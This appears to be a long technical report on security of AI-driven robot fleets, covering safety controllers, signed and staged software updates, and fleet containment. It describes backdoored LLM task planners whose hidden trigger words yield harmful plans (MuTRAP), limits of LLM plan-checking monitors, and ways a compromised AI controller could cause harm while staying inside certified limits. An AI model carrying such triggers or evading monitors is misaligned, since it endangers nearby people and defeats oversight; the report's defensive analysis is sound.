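Engineers who follow today's standards have a strong argument that separate safety-rated controllers already solve much of the fleet problem. Such a controller stops the arm when somebody comes too close, whether the command came from a design error, a thief with a signing key or a model that learned unwanted behaviour in training, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Every robot has its own controller, so even if an attacker took over the AI model on all 5,000, the robots would mostly still stop for people.

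Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a mathematical version of this argument. In their model, an untrusted program, such as an AI model, proposes actions. At each step, a separate check works out a set of permitted actions. If the proposal is outside the set, a separately certified fallback takes over. Over T steps, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most

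α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α₁ is the highest chance that the permitted set at step 1 contains an action the check should have excluded, and the α terms for later steps are defined the same way. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the safety design, including the fallback. The untrusted program does not appear in the sum, so the limit stays the same even if somebody replaces it with a hostile one while the robot is running.

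The proof depends on two conditions that resemble the first two questions of the independence test. The untrusted program must have no route to the motors that bypasses the check, and the check may not rely on data from that program. When both conditions hold, a maker doesn't have to predict how a compromised AI model will behave, which is a major advantage because nobody can list everything a large model might do.

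If the check judges each proposed movement separately, an attacker can keep proposing movements until it makes a mistake. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous movements. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one dangerous movement gets through is 40% after 10 dangerous proposals and 92% after 50. Working out the whole set of permitted movements beforehand avoids this problem, because extra attempts do not enlarge the set.

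A safety function that only compares measured speed with a limit is hard to defeat through repeated attempts, but newer ones that use AI to detect people may be easier. Agility Robotics plans to run human detection for its next Digit robot on an NVIDIA computing platform. An attacker could look for a blind spot in such a detector by having one robot approach a dummy from many angles. If the detector missed the dummy from one angle, the attacker could make every robot with that detector approach people from that angle.

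Sensors set another limit. Suppose a crouching picker and a box look exactly alike to the scanner, but the robot should stop only for the picker. Wan and colleagues show that in such cases

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance that the check permits a dangerous action, β is the chance that it fails to permit a useful one, and δ measures how different the two situations look to the sensors. If they look identical, δ is 0. A maker who accepts an α of 1% must then accept a β of at least 99%, so the robot would stop for nearly every box.

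If a robot's sensors can't tell two situations apart, a different kind of sensor might help, such as a heat camera or a bumper that detects contact, but more computing power won't. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that layers of protection use partly independent evidence. For a fleet, this means the safety function should not get its picture of the surroundings from the AI model that plans the movements.

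### Safety settings that somebody can change remotely

The processor in NVIDIA's Halos robot safety platform has a safety section with its own power supply and clock, physically isolated from the main computing section. This separation protects the safety functions if the AI software crashes or overloads its part of the chip. A false update could still reach the safety section, depending on how the robot maker loads its software.

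The platform also includes a design that uses cameras in the building to control a robot's safety functions. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift keeps stopping inside a lorry trailer because its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the cameras show no workers in the loading area, the system suspends the forklift's own safety functions. It turns them back on if a worker enters or the camera images become unreliable. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept.

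This is a reasonable way to keep the forklift working, and the cameras may detect a worker whom the forklift can't. But it also lets a system outside the robot switch off the robot's protection. An attacker who could make the cameras report an empty loading area might mute the safety functions while people were there. The assessor should therefore add the camera system to the list of shared elements and record how many robots it can mute. A monitored speed limit that stays active during muting would reduce the possible harm.

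In 2017, attackers used malware, later named Triton, to tamper with the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were supposed to shut the plant down in dangerous conditions. They reached the controllers through a computer that engineers used to program them. A key switch could have blocked changes to the program, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. Nobody was injured, and the malware was discovered because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down.

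Triton affected one plant, and the attackers needed detailed knowledge of its equipment. It is still a useful warning for robot makers because the safety controllers it targeted were built for high reliability and separate from those that ran the plant. The example robot's separate design could fail similarly if technicians left the key switches on and their programming computers were connected to the network.

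### Harm within the certified limits

A safety-rated controller may work perfectly and still allow harm that its designers didn't consider. Suppose a compromised robot slowly places a 15-kilogram box on the edge of a shelf 2 metres high. The safety functions don't intervene, because the arm stays below its speed limit, nobody is near the scanner, and none of them checks where the robot puts its load. The box could later fall on somebody. By the time it reached the floor, it would have about 290 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 30 times that of the arm and box moving at 1 metre per second.

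A compromised AI controller could also block a warehouse's exits by parking the 17 robots running there in front of the doors. The safety-rated controllers would not intervene, because the robots would be stationary with their arms still. Pressing the emergency stop would leave them where they are.

Makers can address some of these cases with physical barriers. A raised shelf edge keeps a box from sliding off, and posts can keep robots out of doorways. Both work regardless of the software and protect against every robot in the building. Other cases are harder, such as a robot that delivers the wrong medicine at a safe speed. To prevent this, the robot's safety-rated controller would have to check whether the robot is doing the task correctly, which would make the controller more complex and harder to verify.

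Many consumer robots have no safety-rated controller. Their bump sensors and stop buttons may report to the main computer, which also connects to the internet. This may be acceptable for a light vacuum cleaner because its motors are too weak to cause serious injury. A 90-kilogram mower needs protection that its main computer can't switch off. Without evidence of such protection, an assessor should assume that a compromise of the main computer disables every safeguard except the mechanical ones.

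### Walking robots may fall when the power goes off

A walking robot needs power to keep its balance, so switching it off does not make it safe. Its joints may give way. Brakes can lock the joints, but a robot that freezes mid-step may tip over.

A study group at the engineering association IEEE concluded in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) that a humanoid may be unsafe even with all its joints braked and the power off, and that designers should generally assume a locked pose is unstable. The average humanoid in the group's survey was 163 centimetres tall and weighed 66 kilograms. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 520 joules, or 52 times the energy of the example robot's arm and box moving at 1 metre per second.

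An earlier version of Agility Robotics' Digit had its safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell if communication failed. The company then put a safety-rated controller on board, which meets PL d according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. It also added a category 1 stop, which Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* says keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately.

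A category 1 stop handles a lost connection but may fail in a compromise, because the robot's balance software still controls the legs while the robot is stopping. If that software runs on the compromised computer, the attacker controls how the robot moves until the power goes off. The safety-rated controller can set a deadline for cutting the power, but the robot can still do harm before then. With a two-second deadline and a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, it could walk 3 metres towards somebody and then fall another 1.6 metres, so people would have to stay about 4.6 metres away.

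In a simpler example from the IEEE group, the robot stops stepping when somebody enters a zone around it. The zone's radius could equal the robot's height, adjusted for its movement. The group offers this only as an illustration and assumes that the robot responds correctly.

Running the balance software on a separate, protected computer would help, but certifying it is difficult. Performance levels cover equipment failures, and a robot can lose its balance on a slippery floor without any part failing. The group found no standard method for testing whether balance functions are safe enough. It also questioned the usual rule that a stop must not create new hazards, since a robot may have to step or swing an arm to avoid falling and could hit somebody.

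ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), for machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so the requirements may still change considerably. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and does not cover household use. A second part will deal with installing the robots for particular jobs.

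Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. That would put publication around the middle of 2028. Germany's standards body, DIN, has been planning national adoption since March 2026, according to its *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

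In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a new Digit robot designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Koetsier reports that it will ship in 2027. Agility is helping to write the ISO standard, so the robot's design may anticipate many of the requirements. But the first customers will probably have to judge the robot's safety before the standard is finished.

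### Protection that works without the network

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "per-robot safety floor" for the protection a robot still has without network support. It includes on-board balance control, limits on contact forces, filters that block unsafe movements, and ways of falling that reduce damage. They recommend that every function that uses the network fall back on it when communication fails. In one design they describe, the robot reuses the latest result from an edge server if the next one arrives too late.

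Every robot in a fleet needs this protection because a network fault can affect many of them together. Nguyen and colleagues point out that even simultaneous transmissions can leave several robots with outdated shared information at once.

There is some evidence for the individual parts. In the GentleHumanoid project, researchers made the upper body of a Unitree G1 yield on contact while it hugged people or helped them stand up. They could set the force threshold between 5 and 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 0.5 to 1.5 litres of water. But there is little evidence that humanoids stay safe when the network fails. Nguyen and colleagues found only two studies that reported falls under communication delay, both with simulated robots. None of the studies they reviewed measured contact forces during network problems.

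Even good results from such tests would mainly cover withheld signals. Force limits and movement filters are often software, so a false update could remove them. Some robots learn during training to avoid unsafe movements, but that protection is stored in the AI model's weights and is lost if an attacker replaces the model.

A maker can test both problems on one robot, with a dummy in place of a person. It first disconnects the network while the robot is moving and records whether the robot falls or hits the dummy. It then reconnects the robot, installs a hostile program through the normal update channel and repeats the test. If a force limit works only in the first test, the assessor can rely on it during a network failure but can't use it to reduce the estimate of 500 injuries from a false update.

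## Setting requirements for AI models and software updates

The maker can run that test because it holds the signing key. It should be very hard for anyone else to install a hostile program through the normal update channel, and a program that does get through should not reach 5,000 robots in one night. The target for the example fleet is the limit of 50 robots per event, which follows from allowing at most five people to be harmed.

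### Signatures from several key holders

If the robots accept any update that carries one particular signature, whoever steals that key controls the fleet. The Update Framework, an open specification for protecting software updates, divides the authority among several roles, each with its own keys. A maker can give a role several key holders and set a threshold, the minimum number who have to sign. A robot looking for a new AI model would go through these steps:

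1. It reads the root file, which lists the trusted keys and the threshold for every role. The maker installs the first copy at the factory.
2. It downloads the timestamp file, which a server signs again at short intervals. An expired file suggests that somebody is holding back updates.
3. It uses the timestamp file to check the snapshot file, which lists current version numbers. This keeps an attacker from combining old and new files that never belonged together.
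4. It reads the targets file, which gives the size and hash of each update. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. The robot downloads the model, computes the hash itself and rejects the model if the two differ.

The server needs the timestamp key all the time, so that key is at high risk. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this risk as a reason to keep the timestamp key separate from the snapshot keys, which can then stay offline, for example in a safe.

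Suppose three people hold keys for the targets file and any two must sign it. If each key has a 1% chance of theft per year and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two in the same year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. But if the same administrator manages the laptops that hold all three keys, and a thief has a 0.2% chance per year of taking over the administrator's account, the total rises to about 0.23%, nearly all of it from the risk to that account.

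A second signature also adds little if the second signer signs whatever the first one sends. For ordinary software, the second signer can rebuild the program from its source code and compare the hashes. This rarely works for a large AI model, because retraining it usually produces slightly different weights.

The signature threshold for the root file matters most, because whoever controls that file can name new keys for every other role. Makers can easily overlook this threshold. The manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*, for a device-update product from Foundries.io, gives a default of two signatures for production releases but only one for the root. With those defaults, a thief with one root key could appoint two signers of their own. The Update Framework warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible once a thief has stolen enough root keys to meet the threshold.

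Requiring signatures from several key holders can also delay an urgent correction. If each holder can be reached within an hour 90% of the time, two holders who must both sign can be reached within the hour 81% of the time. A third holder is worth having as a spare, because if any two of the three can sign, this rises to 97%.

### Uptane's two repositories

Uptane is a standard that adapts this approach to vehicles, which contain many small computers. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), manufacturers using earlier systems had to choose between tailoring updates to each vehicle and withstanding a break-in. Tailoring requires a key on a connected server, but a key must stay offline to be safe from a break-in. Uptane does both by using two repositories. People control the image repository, where they sign the available software. The director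 repository, which is mostly automated, selects what each vehicle should install.

To update a robot, its main computer would send the director a signed list of the software on all the robot's computers. The director would compare the list with its inventory and sign instructions for that robot. The robot would then check that both repositories had signed for the same file. The computer due to receive the file would check that the file suits its hardware, has the right hash and isn't older than the installed version. It should install the file only when it is safe to do so, such as when the robot is parked.

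An attacker would have to compromise both repositories to install a new program. An attacker who compromised only the director repository could still choose a file that the maker has already signed and send it to every robot at once.

Uptane lets small computers do a simpler check that may cover only the director's signature. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* says that such a computer has no truly secure way to invalidate a stolen key. This weakness may be acceptable in a computer that controls a status light. Any computer that can move or stop the robot should do the full check, even if this means buying a more powerful chip.

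### Genuine signatures on dangerous models

A valid signature shows that the key holders approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are safe. The Update Framework treats the files it delivers as "opaque", and malware inside a trusted package is outside Uptane's scope.

This gap is wide for an AI model. Somebody may have tampered with the training data, or the model may have picked up unwanted behaviour without any attacker. The key holders would sign a dangerous model in good faith, because they can't tell what it will do by reading its billions of weights. Gong and colleagues describe how a hidden backdoor in a saved model can affect the robot's other components and lead to unsafe movement.

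*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026) tested how well an attacker can hide such a backdoor in a task planner. Task planners are language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps for a robot. Developers often leave the large model unchanged on a server and train a small add-on that adapts it to one robot's work. The researchers tampered only with the add-on, so that the planner behaved normally until a request contained a certain trigger word.

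Researchers tampered with seven open models, building two triggers into each. When a trigger was present, the planners produced between 97.3% and 100% of the intended harmful steps. Without a trigger, they scored at least 99.4% for avoiding such steps. Their performance on ordinary tasks did not reveal the tampering either. In a simulated home, the five tampered planners tested completed slightly more of six everyday tasks on average than the clean versions did, with Llama-2-7B completing 70.7% against 68.8%. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, a request to serve an apple ended with a toy knife cutting a toy hand.

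Testers might be able to expose a backdoor by adding random words to requests. In a planner with ten triggers, unrelated words also set off the harmful plan in 2.5% of cases. If that rate held for random words in general, 100 requests with a random word added would have a 92% chance of exposing the backdoor. But the rate comes from GPT2-Large, a small, old model, and a backdoor with fewer triggers might be harder to find.

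The experiments covered only household tasks and non-proprietary models of at most 8 billion weights. The attacker also needs access to the training process or its data, and a way to put the trigger into a request. In a warehouse, the attacker might put it in the text of an order. Because the add-on is tiny compared with the model, a rule that applies only to "new models" could miss it. The rule should cover every file that can change how the robot plans or moves.

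### Checking plans before the robot acts

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, proposed a defence against compromised planners. A second language model judges each step of a plan and halts the robot if a step looks malicious. PROTEA first removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the judge's input, because they could interfere with its judgement. It also records how each step changes the surroundings. If the robot pours bleach into a cup and uses the cup for coffee many steps later, the record still shows that the cup contained bleach.

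For the test, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours, such as switching on a microwave with a metal fork inside. They inserted these behaviours into harmless plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six language models served as judges, either reading the whole plan in one pass or using PROTEA's step-by-step method. The results for the three stronger judges were:

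| Judge | Harmful plans caught, one pass | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, one pass | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these judge models, checking every step caught about as many harmful plans as checking in one pass, but it caused more false alarms because the judges flagged harmless steps that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a rubbish bin. The other three judges caught only 51% to 79% of the harmful plans in one pass, and PROTEA helped them considerably.

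All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better. But the test included no plans from planners with a MuTRAP backdoor, and none of its six categories of harm covers a robot that strikes or cuts a person. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and has access to the true state of the surroundings. If the judge and planner come in the same update, an attacker can replace both.

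False alarms would be the main problem in a warehouse, where almost all plans are harmless. If each of the 17 running robots makes 20 plans an hour and the judge wrongly stops 1% of them, staff would have to deal with three or four false alarms an hour and might soon start to dismiss them.

Robots that use the same plan checker may all miss the same harmful plan, so a checker that catches 95% of harmful plans would not necessarily protect 95% of the fleet. A plan checker is still worth requiring because it can catch harm that a laser scanner doesn't detect, such as a badly placed box, but it can't replace a limit on how many robots receive a new model at the same time.

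### A separate channel for safety software

A signed model may contain a hidden trigger, so it should not be able to change the safety functions. A suitable requirement would be that the safety-rated controller never accepts files signed with the keys for AI models. The design with a cable and key switch at each robot is the strictest, but a second server with its own keys could also meet the requirement. Uptane lets a manufacturer require signatures from two parties for the same file, so the supplier of the safety-rated controller and the robot maker could each block a bad release.

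An inspector can test whether the two update channels are separate by listing every person, account and machine that could release an update through each one, and checking that none appears on both lists.

This requirement would keep the scanner and speed limit working after a false AI update, but it would not protect people in the scanner's blind spots. It would also give the maker more software combinations to test. If three versions of the safety software and four of the AI model are in use, there are 12 combinations.

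### Staged rollout

Suppose the maker sends a new AI model to 1% of the example fleet on day 0, to 10% in total by day 2 and to all robots by day 4. The number of robots affected by a fault then depends on when somebody notices it:

| When the fault shows | Robots with the update |
|---|---|
| Within hours | 50 |
| On day 3 | 500 |
| On day 30 | 5,000 |

The first stage just meets the limit of 50 robots. But if an attacker or a fault in training has produced a model that misbehaves only from day 30, all 5,000 robots will have it by then. A longer waiting period would help only if it lasted until after the misbehavior began, and an attacker who knows the schedule can choose a later date.

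Rare faults can also get through because the robots run for a limited time before the general release. At 6,000 hours a year per robot, the first 50 robots run for a combined total of about 1,640 hours in two days, and the 500 robots in the next stage add about 16,400 hours.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance that it shows by day 2 | Chance that it shows by day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 robot-hours | 81% | Almost 100% |
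| Once in 10,000 robot-hours | 15% | 84% |
| Once in a million robot-hours | 0.2% | 2% |

These chances assume that faults occur independently. If all 50 robots are in two similar warehouses, they may never encounter the situation that exposes the fault. Choosing one robot in each of 50 warehouses gives a better test, though robots running different models then have to share the aisles.

The CrowdStrike accident shows the risk of releasing an update without stages. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a new data file to Windows computers running its security software. The file made the software look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. A first stage of 1% would have limited this to about 85,000 if someone had checked the results before continuing.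 The crashes began almost immediately, so waiting even an hour after that stage could have been enough to reveal the fault.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but not the files that helped the program recognise new kinds of attack, and its test tool had wrongly passed the faulty file. Robot makers could easily make the same exception for maps or settings, which Waymo changed on all affected cars in a single day. Feng and colleagues put updates, cloud training and the data that connect a fleet to shared models in the same layer of a robot system. A requirement for staged rollout should cover that whole layer.

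CrowdStrike's accident is weaker evidence about attacks, because a hidden trigger is harder to notice than a crashed computer. CrowdStrike also had a reason to release updates quickly, since customers without the latest file might miss a new attack. The example fleet's maker faces the same conflict between speed and staged release. If it sends an urgent security fix in the usual stages, 450 robots wait two days and 4,500 wait four, a total of 18,900 robot-days of exposure.

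A maker could provide a faster route for emergency updates, but an attacker would mark a false update as urgent, so this route should require more signatures than the normal one. Alternatively, the maker could first send a temporary restriction, such as switching off the network function that contains the flaw, and then release the full correction in stages. The robots would have to accept only restrictions through the emergency route. Even then, an attacker could use it to stop work in all 200 warehouses.

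### Going back to the previous version

If the first 50 robots behave badly, the maker will want to reinstall the previous model. Uptane recommends that each computer keep a backup of its last working software. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the backup takes 14 gigabytes, a modest amount of storage for a robot.

But attackers can also use old versions, which may contain known flaws. Uptane therefore has computers reject software with a lower release number than the installed version. Such a strict check could also block a legitimate return to the old model, unless the maker signs that model again with a higher number. The key holders must do the signing, so they should prepare and test the signed copy before the rollout begins.

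A robot can return to its earlier software only if its recovery program still works after a bad update. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly, but many computers crashed at every restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, one at a time. A robot should store its recovery program in memory that an AI update can't change, and should run it automatically if the new software fails its first checks.

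Checking new software and restoring the previous version if it fails gives limited protection against a hostile update. The update may pass the first checks and misbehave later. The previous model may contain the same hidden trigger if both were trained on the same data, so the maker has to find out when the problem began before choosing a version to restore.

### Consent from each site

A warehouse could also have the right to approve each update before its robots install it. Its staff know when the aisles are busy and can keep people away from a robot during its first run with a new model. They could test the model on one robot, using a dummy in place of a person, and approve it for the other 24 only if the test goes well.

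The maker still has to coordinate the order in which sites try the model, because starting with one robot at each site does not stage the rollout across the fleet. If all 200 warehouses try the model on one robot on the same morning, 200 robots will have it, which is four times the limit.

Consent protects against a break-in at the maker only if the robot itself checks for it, for example through a key switch or a signature from a server in the warehouse. If customers consent by ticking a box on the maker's website, an attacker who controls that website can tick it for all 200 sites. Consent also has to cover everything the maker sends. CrowdStrike's customers could stay one or two versions behind on the main program, but not on the data file that crashed their computers. The company later gave them control over such files as well.

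Warehouse managers cannot judge whether a model contains a hidden trigger, and many would probably approve every update after the first few. Others would postpone updates for months, leaving known flaws unfixed and forcing the maker to support many versions. A reasonable compromise would let sites choose when to install a security fix within a fixed period, such as a week, and postpone other updates for longer.

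### Updates only at charging stations

Under one example policy from Vermeer and colleagues, robots would receive software updates only while at rest and connected by wire to an authorised charging station. The policy is meant to ensure that robots get their updates regularly, including urgent ones, to prevent updates from disturbing robots at work, and to give outsiders less opportunity to take over a robot or insert malware during an update. Vermeer and colleagues add that any actual rule would need careful thought about practical difficulties and trade-offs.

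In the example fleet, the rule would help most against attacks by radio. A compromised robot could not send a false update to its neighbours, and somebody in the car park could not install one over Wi-Fi. The rule works only if the robot's hardware or protected software blocks wireless installation. An attacker could still get around it by using a flaw that lets them run a program without the update function, like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth set-up.

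The rule does much less against a stolen signing key. If the charging stations get their updates from the maker's server, a false update with a genuine signature will come through the cable too. If every robot charges at least once every eight hours, all 5,000 could have it in that time. The stations would also become a new shared element to protect and maintain, and with one for every five robots, the fleet would have 1,000 of them.

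The stations would be more valuable if they also slowed the spread. Each could hold a new model for a waiting period set by a switch on the station, with different periods in different warehouses. Alternatively, staff could bring updates to the station on a storage device, so that the station needs no connection to the maker. Doing this across a fleet's 200 sites would be laborious but possible for a few releases a year. It would not suit the factory described by Nguyen and colleagues, where robots receive new skills every night.

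Another of RAND's example policies would bar artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) from building or downloading a robot's control program without direct human authorisation and supervision. The simplest way to apply this to a fleet is to have people hold the signing keys, so that no automated system can reach the signing threshold alone. Those people would still need some way to check what they sign.

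### Existing rules for cars

Car makers already have to follow a regulation on software updates, UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021. New cars in the European Union have had to comply since July 2024. Before getting approval for a vehicle type, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, and the certificate is valid for at most three years. Authorities can therefore inspect the manufacturer's update procedures without examining every line of code.

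The manufacturer must identify which vehicles an update is for and confirm that it is compatible with their hardware and software. The manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects any system that the authorities have approved, and get further approval if necessary. It must protect updates against tampering and keep records of them.

For over-the-air updates, the manufacturer must inform the user and make sure the vehicle has enough power to finish the update. If the installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. If installing an update while driving could be dangerous, the vehicle must not be drivable during the installation.

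Robot makers could adopt most of this with few changes. The regulation shows that an authority can require an audited update process for millions of products, although a good process doesn't prove that a model is free of hidden triggers. Its main omission for fleets is that, like the ISO 12100 draft's clause on remote updates, it sets no limit on how many vehicles may receive an update at once. EU cybersecurity law also requires security updates for many connected products, but that requirement doesn't limit how many products may receive an update at once.

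### Random delays in car chargers

A British rule for electric-car chargers comes closer to a fleet-level requirement. Many drivers set their cars to charge when cheap electricity begins, so their chargers might switch on in the same second. A million 7-kilowatt chargers would together draw 7 gigawatts, more than twice the planned output of the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station.

The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers in Great Britain to wait a random time, by default up to 10 minutes, before they start charging or change the charging rate. If a million chargers started at random times over 10 minutes, they would add about 700 megawatts a minute, which gives the grid operator time to respond. The owner can override the delay. The requirement applies to each charger because many acting together could endanger the grid, even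 though no single one could.

If the update server decides which robots belong to the first 1% of a staged rollout, an attacker who controls the server and has the signing keys can skip the stages and send a false update to every robot at once. Having each robot wait for a random time of up to four days after it first receives an update would remove this weakness. The attacker can't shorten the wait from the server, as long as neither an AI update nor a remote command can change it. If the maker discovers the theft after one hour, about 52 robots have the false update, compared with 1,250 after a full day.

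The maker also needs a way to cancel the update on the remaining robots. An attacker can block a cancellation message, just like a remote stop command. It would be safer for each robot to require a second approval at the end of its wait, signed by different people with different keys, and to keep its old software if that approval doesn't arrive. The attacker would then have to forge the approval, which is much harder than blocking a message.

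The same delay would hold up an urgent fix, so the robots need an override like the one on the chargers. It should work only through a switch on each robot. If turning the switch takes two minutes, one employee could update the 25 robots in a warehouse in less than an hour, but a remote attacker could not use the switches to update a fleet of 5,000.

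## Setting requirements for containing, stopping and restoring a fleet

Random delays and second approvals slow a false update, but they fail if an attacker steals both sets of keys, or if a model misbehaves only after every robot has it. A maker therefore also needs requirements for when prevention fails. Some limit how many robots one compromise can reach, and others let people stop those robots and put them back to work safely.

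### Capping the robots under one authority

A command authority is the smallest group of people, keys and servers that can command a set of robots without anyone else's agreement. The example fleet has one authority for all 5,000 robots, because they trust the same signing key and get their software from the same server. If a rule capped each authority at 250 robots, the maker would have to divide the fleet into 20 authorities. Each would cover ten warehouses and have its own update server, support staff and logins.

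This achieves little if all 20 authorities trust one signing key. A thief with that key would still need to deliver a false update through 20 servers, but if one company set them all up in the same way, they probably share the same flaws.

| What the attacker has | Robots within reach if all trust one key | Robots within reach with 20 keys |
|---|---|---|
| One authority's servers and logins, but no signing key | 250 | 250 |
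| One signing key and a way into all the update servers | 5,000 | 250 |
| A hidden trigger in a model that every authority installs | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Separate keys make no difference in the last row, because all 20 teams would sign the same model.

Whether a cap of 250 robots is low enough depends on the robot's design. In the shared design, where a false update can switch off the scanner, 250 robots could strike 25 people, five times the limit set for the example fleet. In the separate design, only people in the scanner's blind spots are still exposed, and the expected number struck falls to about one. A maker using the shared design would need a cap of 50 robots, and therefore 100 authorities.

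Each additional authority adds a key that could be stolen. If each key has a 1% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft rises from 1% with a single key to 18% with 20. The average number of robots affected stays at 50 a year, whether one key controls 5,000 robots (0.01 × 5,000) or 20 keys control 250 each (20 × 0.01 × 250). Using 20 keys replaces a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent incidents, which is usually better because the maker can warn the other 19 authorities after the first theft. It would be worse if the maker couldn't find enough competent people to guard 20 keys.

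The maker should also consider where each authority's warehouses are. If 30 warehouses surround one city and one authority covers ten neighbouring ones, a compromise of that authority could injure 25 people in the city. Spreading the 30 warehouses over all 20 authorities would leave each with at most two and reduce the number of injuries to five, but support staff would have to travel further.

### Separating sites

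A cap works only if a compromise can't spread from one authority to another. In the example fleet, a repaired robot or a technician's tablet could carry a compromise from the central workshop to a new warehouse. The maker should erase every robot and reinstall its software before it leaves the workshop, and give each authority its own tablets.

Each warehouse should also be able to work for at least a day with its outside connections cut. Otherwise managers will hesitate to disconnect during a suspected attack, because disconnecting would stop all deliveries.

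Robots that learn from each other also need rules for what they share. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in teams controlled by language models, one compromised robot can spread unsafe actions through its messages to the others. They recommend verifying shared knowledge before the whole fleet receives it, checking that information is fresh before a control loop uses it, and recording where commitments and human approvals came from. One defence they describe tests whether a robot's contribution to a shared model could have come from genuine local learning.

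There is little evidence on how well such measures work for robots. None of the skill-sharing studies that the survey compares examined how an unsafe update could spread, although one of the systems sends a full model to every robot after each update. Until someone studies this, a maker could let robots pool experience only with others under the same authority, and test the result before passing it on. Each robot would then learn from 249 others instead of 4,999, so new skills would probably develop more slowly.

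### Do different models fail differently?

A maker could also run different AI models in different parts of the fleet, so that a hidden trigger or design error in one model does not affect all 5,000 robots. This helps only to the extent that the models fail on different occasions.

Software engineers had a similar hope in the 1980s. Several teams would write programs from the same specification, and a system running them side by side would fail only if most of the programs failed together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million inputs.

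The programs were quite reliable, each failing on about 700 inputs on average. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of these inputs eight programs failed at once. Some inputs were harder, and people who had never worked together made mistakes on the same ones.

The second program was still useful. According to the published counts, two programs picked at random both failed on an average of 13 inputs. Using two programs was therefore about 54 times better than using one, though it would have been about 1,900 times better if their failures had been independent.

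AI models may have more in common than the students' programs did, because developers train them on similar data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula for effective sample size, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation may come from the questions, since an unexpected event makes everyone's forecasts less accurate.

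*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. If that pattern also holds for robots, using different models will give less protection as the models improve. Robots from competing makers might also have little diversity if both makers adapt the same open model.

These experiments measured ordinary mistakes in answering questions, so they are weak evidence about robot movements or attacks. A hidden trigger planted in one model's training data would not affect a model trained on other data. But an attacker with a signing key that all the robots trust could replace all the models, however different they were.

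The maker can measure how often two models fail in the same scenes on its own robots. Suppose models A and B each fail in 200 of 10,000 staged scenes. If they failed independently, they would fail together in about four. If they fail together in 100, B also fails in half of the scenes where A fails, so an assessor should count on B to prevent only the other half of A's failures.

Splitting a fleet between two models roughly doubles the cost of testing, and each model gets data from only half the robots. The best reason to accept these drawbacks is that the maker can switch off one model without stopping the whole fleet. A useful requirement would therefore specify two models with different developers, base models, training data and signing keys, and enough robots on each to keep essential deliveries going.

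### Three ways to stop a fleet

The simplest way to stop the robots is to press the stop button on each one. At 30 seconds per robot, one person needs 12.5 minutes to stop the 25 robots in a warehouse. In that time, the last robot could travel 750 metres at 1 metre per second. Five people could finish in two and a half minutes.

A site-wide cut-off stops every robot with one button. The robots run on batteries, so switching off the mains electricity won't stop them. A transmitter in the warehouse could instead broadcast a signed permission to move, repeated several times a second. Each robot's safety-rated controller would receive it directly and brake if half a second passed without a valid permission. A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared would stop within about a metre. The transmitter needs its own radio and backup battery so that it doesn't depend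 on the main network.

Jamming the radio would therefore stop the robots, as with a wireless stop button, but so would ordinary interference. If each warehouse lost the signal once a month, the fleet would have 2,400 unwanted stops a year, and staff might try to bypass the system.

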